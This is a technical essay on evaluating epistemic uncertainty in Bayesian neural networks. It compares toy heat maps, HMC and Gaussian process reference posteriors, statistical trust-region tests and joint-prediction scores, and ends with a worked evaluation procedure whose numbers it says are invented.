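The two-moons heat maps in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* (Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, 2025) show only predictive entropy. That suits the paper's question of whether networks become less certain when given a higher noise level for an input, but the maps cannot show whether the sampled networks disagree.

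MI maps should use the same colour scale for every method. If each scale runs from zero to the map's own maximum, a network whose MI peaks at 0.02 bits can look the same as one whose MI peaks at 0.6 bits. Haußmann and colleagues fixed the scale for all their entropy and MI maps at 0 to ln 2 nats, the full range for two classes. Small values can be indistinguishable on a fixed scale, so it also helps to print the MI at a few marked points.

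Plotting individual posterior samples can show patterns that a band drawn from the mean and standard deviation hides. If half the samples pass through +1 in a gap in the data and half through −1, the mean there is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. A bell-shaped spread around 0 can have the same mean and standard deviation but represents a different belief about the function.

Several training runs are necessary because a single plot may look good by chance. With ten ensemble members and roughly Gaussian predictions, the estimated standard deviation has a relative standard error of about 24%, so modest differences in width between two bands may be due to chance.

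The plot should also show HMC or a Gaussian process beside the approximation, with the model and prior matched as closely as possible. For HMC, it is best to plot each chain (an independent sampling run) separately. If the chains give different bands in the gap, HMC has not converged there.

### Why there is no agreed correct width

Even exact inference gives different widths under different priors. Suppose the data fix a function's value at x = −1 and x = 1, and the prior is a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel and a variance of 1. The posterior variance at x = 0 is then

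1 − 2e^(−1/ℓ²) / (1 + e^(−2/ℓ²))

where ℓ is the length scale, which sets how quickly the function can change. The table gives the results for a noise variance of 0.25.

| Length scale | Standard deviation at x = 0 | MI (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

All three MI values are exact, yet the largest is about 14 times the smallest. A viewer who expects a smooth function will think the first band is far too wide, and one who expects rapid changes will think the last band is far too narrow.

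Low uncertainty is also hard to judge in narrow gaps in the data. *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) compares average epistemic uncertainty inside and outside gaps in real datasets. None of its models detected a gap about 0.5 wide in a housing variable with a range of 6. The function was also steep there, which made the gap harder to detect. But low uncertainty in a narrow gap is not necessarily a mistake, because if the function is smooth, the data on either side may leave little room for doubt.

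In a regression example, Haußmann and colleagues compared a Gaussian process, MFVI, a neural network with conformal prediction (which sets interval widths from held-out errors), and an ensemble trained to keep its members diverse. All four had close to the stated coverage within the training range. Outside it, their bands differed visibly and none kept the stated coverage. The widths there depended more on the modelling assumptions than on the data.

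People who look at the predictions may also have different purposes. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) construct a problem with one input variable and a known truth. In one region the function changes rapidly and there is little noise, another region has few training data, and a third has a lot of noise. For each of five purposes, they mark the 20% of inputs that are best to reject or label.

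Which inputs to reject depends on the goal. Detecting unfamiliar inputs means rejecting those where data are sparse, reducing avoidable error means rejecting those where the prediction is wrong, and reducing total error means rejecting the noisy ones. The best inputs to label in active learning are different again, and depend on its aim. Someone who expects uncertainty to be higher where data are sparse is therefore applying only one of several reasonable standards.

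Written descriptions of plots can be unreliable too. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich describe dropout in their text as insensitive to input noise on a toy regression task, but their figure caption lists it as one of the two most sensitive methods, so one of these descriptions is probably a mistake.

Authors also choose which figures to publish. *Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) opens with toy plots of its method and states in the caption that the method "correctly assigns higher uncertainty" far from the data. The figure has no reference posterior, so readers can see that uncertainty rises but can't check whether it rises enough.

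### Can a test replace the viewer?

In *Identifying Trust Regions of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) propose a statistical test for each part of the input space. They train one BNN with HMC and another with a cheaper method. At each test input, they measure the distance between the two predictive distributions, and they use these distances to divide the input range into regions. In each region with S test points, they calculate

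A = (1/S) Σ (y − m)² / V

where y is the outcome, m the predicted mean and V the predicted variance. If the predictions are Gaussian and correct, A should be close to 1. A much higher value means that the network is overconfident or biased, and a much lower one that it is too uncertain. Another test checks the coverage of 95% intervals.

In one experiment, the outcome was x³ plus noise with variance 9. The training inputs lay between −5 and 5, with the middle 30% removed, and the test inputs lay between −6 and 6. The tests rejected every method's predictions beyond the training range. In the middle gap, they detected overconfident or biased predictions from two methods based on Kalman filters but accepted the predictions of MFVI and probabilistic backpropagation.

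The accepted methods did not necessarily have the right MI. In the gap, x³ stays between about −3.4 and 3.4, while the noise has a standard deviation of 3. With 200 test points in a region and the study's 1% significance level, the test accepts values of A between about 0.76 and 1.28. A network with no function uncertainty would typically pass if its mean was wrong by less than about 1.6. A network with an accurate mean and an MI above about 0.2 bits would typically fail for being too uncertain, even if it matched the exact posterior.

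The method thus identifies regions where predictions match outcomes, which is what Walker and colleagues set out to do. On another task without a gap, it detected every region beyond the training data. But it needs labelled test points in each region and a BNN trained with HMC, and it currently works only on problems with a single input and output. With ten regions and a 1% significance level, it also has about a 10% chance of rejecting at least one region where the predictions are sound.

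*NAE, Statistically* (2026) tests a Bayesian network that estimates probability densities, measuring coverage separately in several regions of a two-dimensional problem. The intervals were too narrow in every region, and generally worst where training data were scarce. But they were worse in one region with dense data than in another with moderately dense data, so distance from the data is only a rough guide to where the estimates fail.

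Another approach is to score predictions for several labels at once. If one sample gives heads a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the averaged probability of two heads in a row is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. If both samples give heads a probability of 0.5, it is 0.25. The averaged probability of heads on a single toss is 0.5 in both cases, so the disagreement between samples shows up only in the prediction for two tosses.

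In *The Neural Testbed*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) used this approach on two-input classification problems that they generated from random networks. The loss in the table is the KL divergence from the true probabilities, so lower is better.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Loss, one label | Loss, ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
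| Bayes by Backprop (a form of MFVI) | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic gradient sampling | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The single network always has an MI of zero, yet the deep ensemble and Bayes by Backprop did hardly any better on ten labels. Adding a fixed random function to each ensemble member reduced the loss by a quarter. Accuracy and ECE did not show this. The test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs, so the usual benchmark barely tests predictions in gaps in the training data unless one adds test inputs there.

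### Do toy results carry over to large tasks?

The evidence is mixed. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022), a follow-up to the testbed, reports that performance on the synthetic problems was highly correlated with performance on real data. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich found that, on both the two-moons dataset and pictures of clothing, only ensembles and one variational method became clearly less confident as input noise increased.

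In Klein's results, HMC had a higher AUROC than MFVI on two moons for eight of ten activation functions. On images of digits and clothing, a network with one hidden layer had an AUROC of 0.99 with HMC and 0.75 with MFVI. But a convolutional network, a type designed for images, reached 0.93 with MFVI. A weakness on a toy task may therefore be much smaller in a different architecture.

Rankings of finer details don't carry over even from one toy task to another. The sigmoid network looked realistic on the sine wave but was overconfident on two moons. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that results can also change between CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet, with some correlations of 0.5 or less. It advises against basing fundamental design choices on toy datasets.

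None of these comparisons checks MI against an accurate reference in a gap between clusters of images. Poor results on a toy plot are a good reason to test a method further, but a plot that looks right is weak evidence about how the method behaves in a large network.

Plotting the large network directly does not solve the problem either, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and a two-dimensional slice leaves out 3,070 directions. A grid with 100 points along each of only ten inputs would need 10²⁰ predictions. A straight line between two photographs passes through blends that look like double exposures, which may not be the unfamiliar images users care about.

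Another way to check predictions on images is to collect many labels for each image. Paplhám and colleagues used a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with about fifty human labels per image, and treated the share of people choosing each label as its true probability. This let them measure each prediction's avoidable error, which MI is supposed to estimate. When fourteen methods were ranked by how well they identified this error, the ranking had almost no correlation with their ranking by OOD detection (0.18 for unfamiliar images similar to the familiar ones and 0.04 for very different ones). Such labels help check predictions on familiar images, but they don't provide information about kinds of images missing from the data.

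### A procedure that combines plots and scores

Suppose a network trained with MFVI has one input, two clusters of training data and a noise variance of 0.25. Midway between the clusters, its MI is 0.1 bits, while HMC with the same model and prior gives 1 bit. By the regression formula, these values correspond to standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.87 for the function. The numbers in the table are invented but consistent with one another.

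| Step | Result | Conclusion so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the decision | The user wants to rely on predictions in the gap | The size of MI matters as well as the ranking |
| 2. Score a random test split | RMSE is 0.51, and noise alone would give 0.50; UCE is 0.006 | Predictions are accurate and well calibrated near the data |
| 3. Calculate AUROC for the gap alone and list raw MI | AUROC is 0.99; MI is 0.01 bits near the data and 0.1 in the gap | The network recognizes the gap as less familiar |
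| 4. Plot the function and outcome bands | In the gap, the function band is three times as wide and the outcome band 6% wider | The shape looks reasonable |
| 5. Add HMC on the same axes | The HMC function band is 4.5 times as wide as the network's | MFVI has removed most of the disagreement |
| 6. Repeat the training and compare HMC chains | Five runs give 0.08 to 0.12 bits; four chains give 0.95 to 1.05 | Neither a bad run nor an unstable reference explains the difference |
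| 7. Repeat HMC with other reasonable priors | MI ranges from 0.6 to 1.3 bits | The network is too certain under all of these priors |
| 8. Measure outcomes in the gap | The average of 20 outcomes at one input is 0.9 above the predicted mean | The result is 4 standard deviations from the network's prediction and 1 from HMC's |

Someone who stopped after step 3 would probably approve the network. Someone who looked only at the network's own plot in step 4 might also approve it, because a function band that triples in width looks like an appropriate response to missing data. The fault becomes clear only when HMC is plotted on the same scale.

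If a smoother prior had given 0.1 bits in step 7, the network's value might have been defensible, but it would still have approximated the user's specified model poorly. The user would then have to decide which prior was more believable.

Step 8 compares the prediction with measured outcomes, but it can miss the fault. The average of 20 outcomes has a standard error of 0.11. If HMC's posterior is right and both methods predict the same mean, the average has a 39% chance of falling within two standard deviations of the network's prediction, in which case the test misses the fault. Measuring at several well-separated inputs makes this less likely, but taking more measurements at the same input helps very little.

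If a network is too large for HMC, steps 5 to 7 require a smaller network trained in the same way. Measurements in the gap then become the main evidence about the large network itself.
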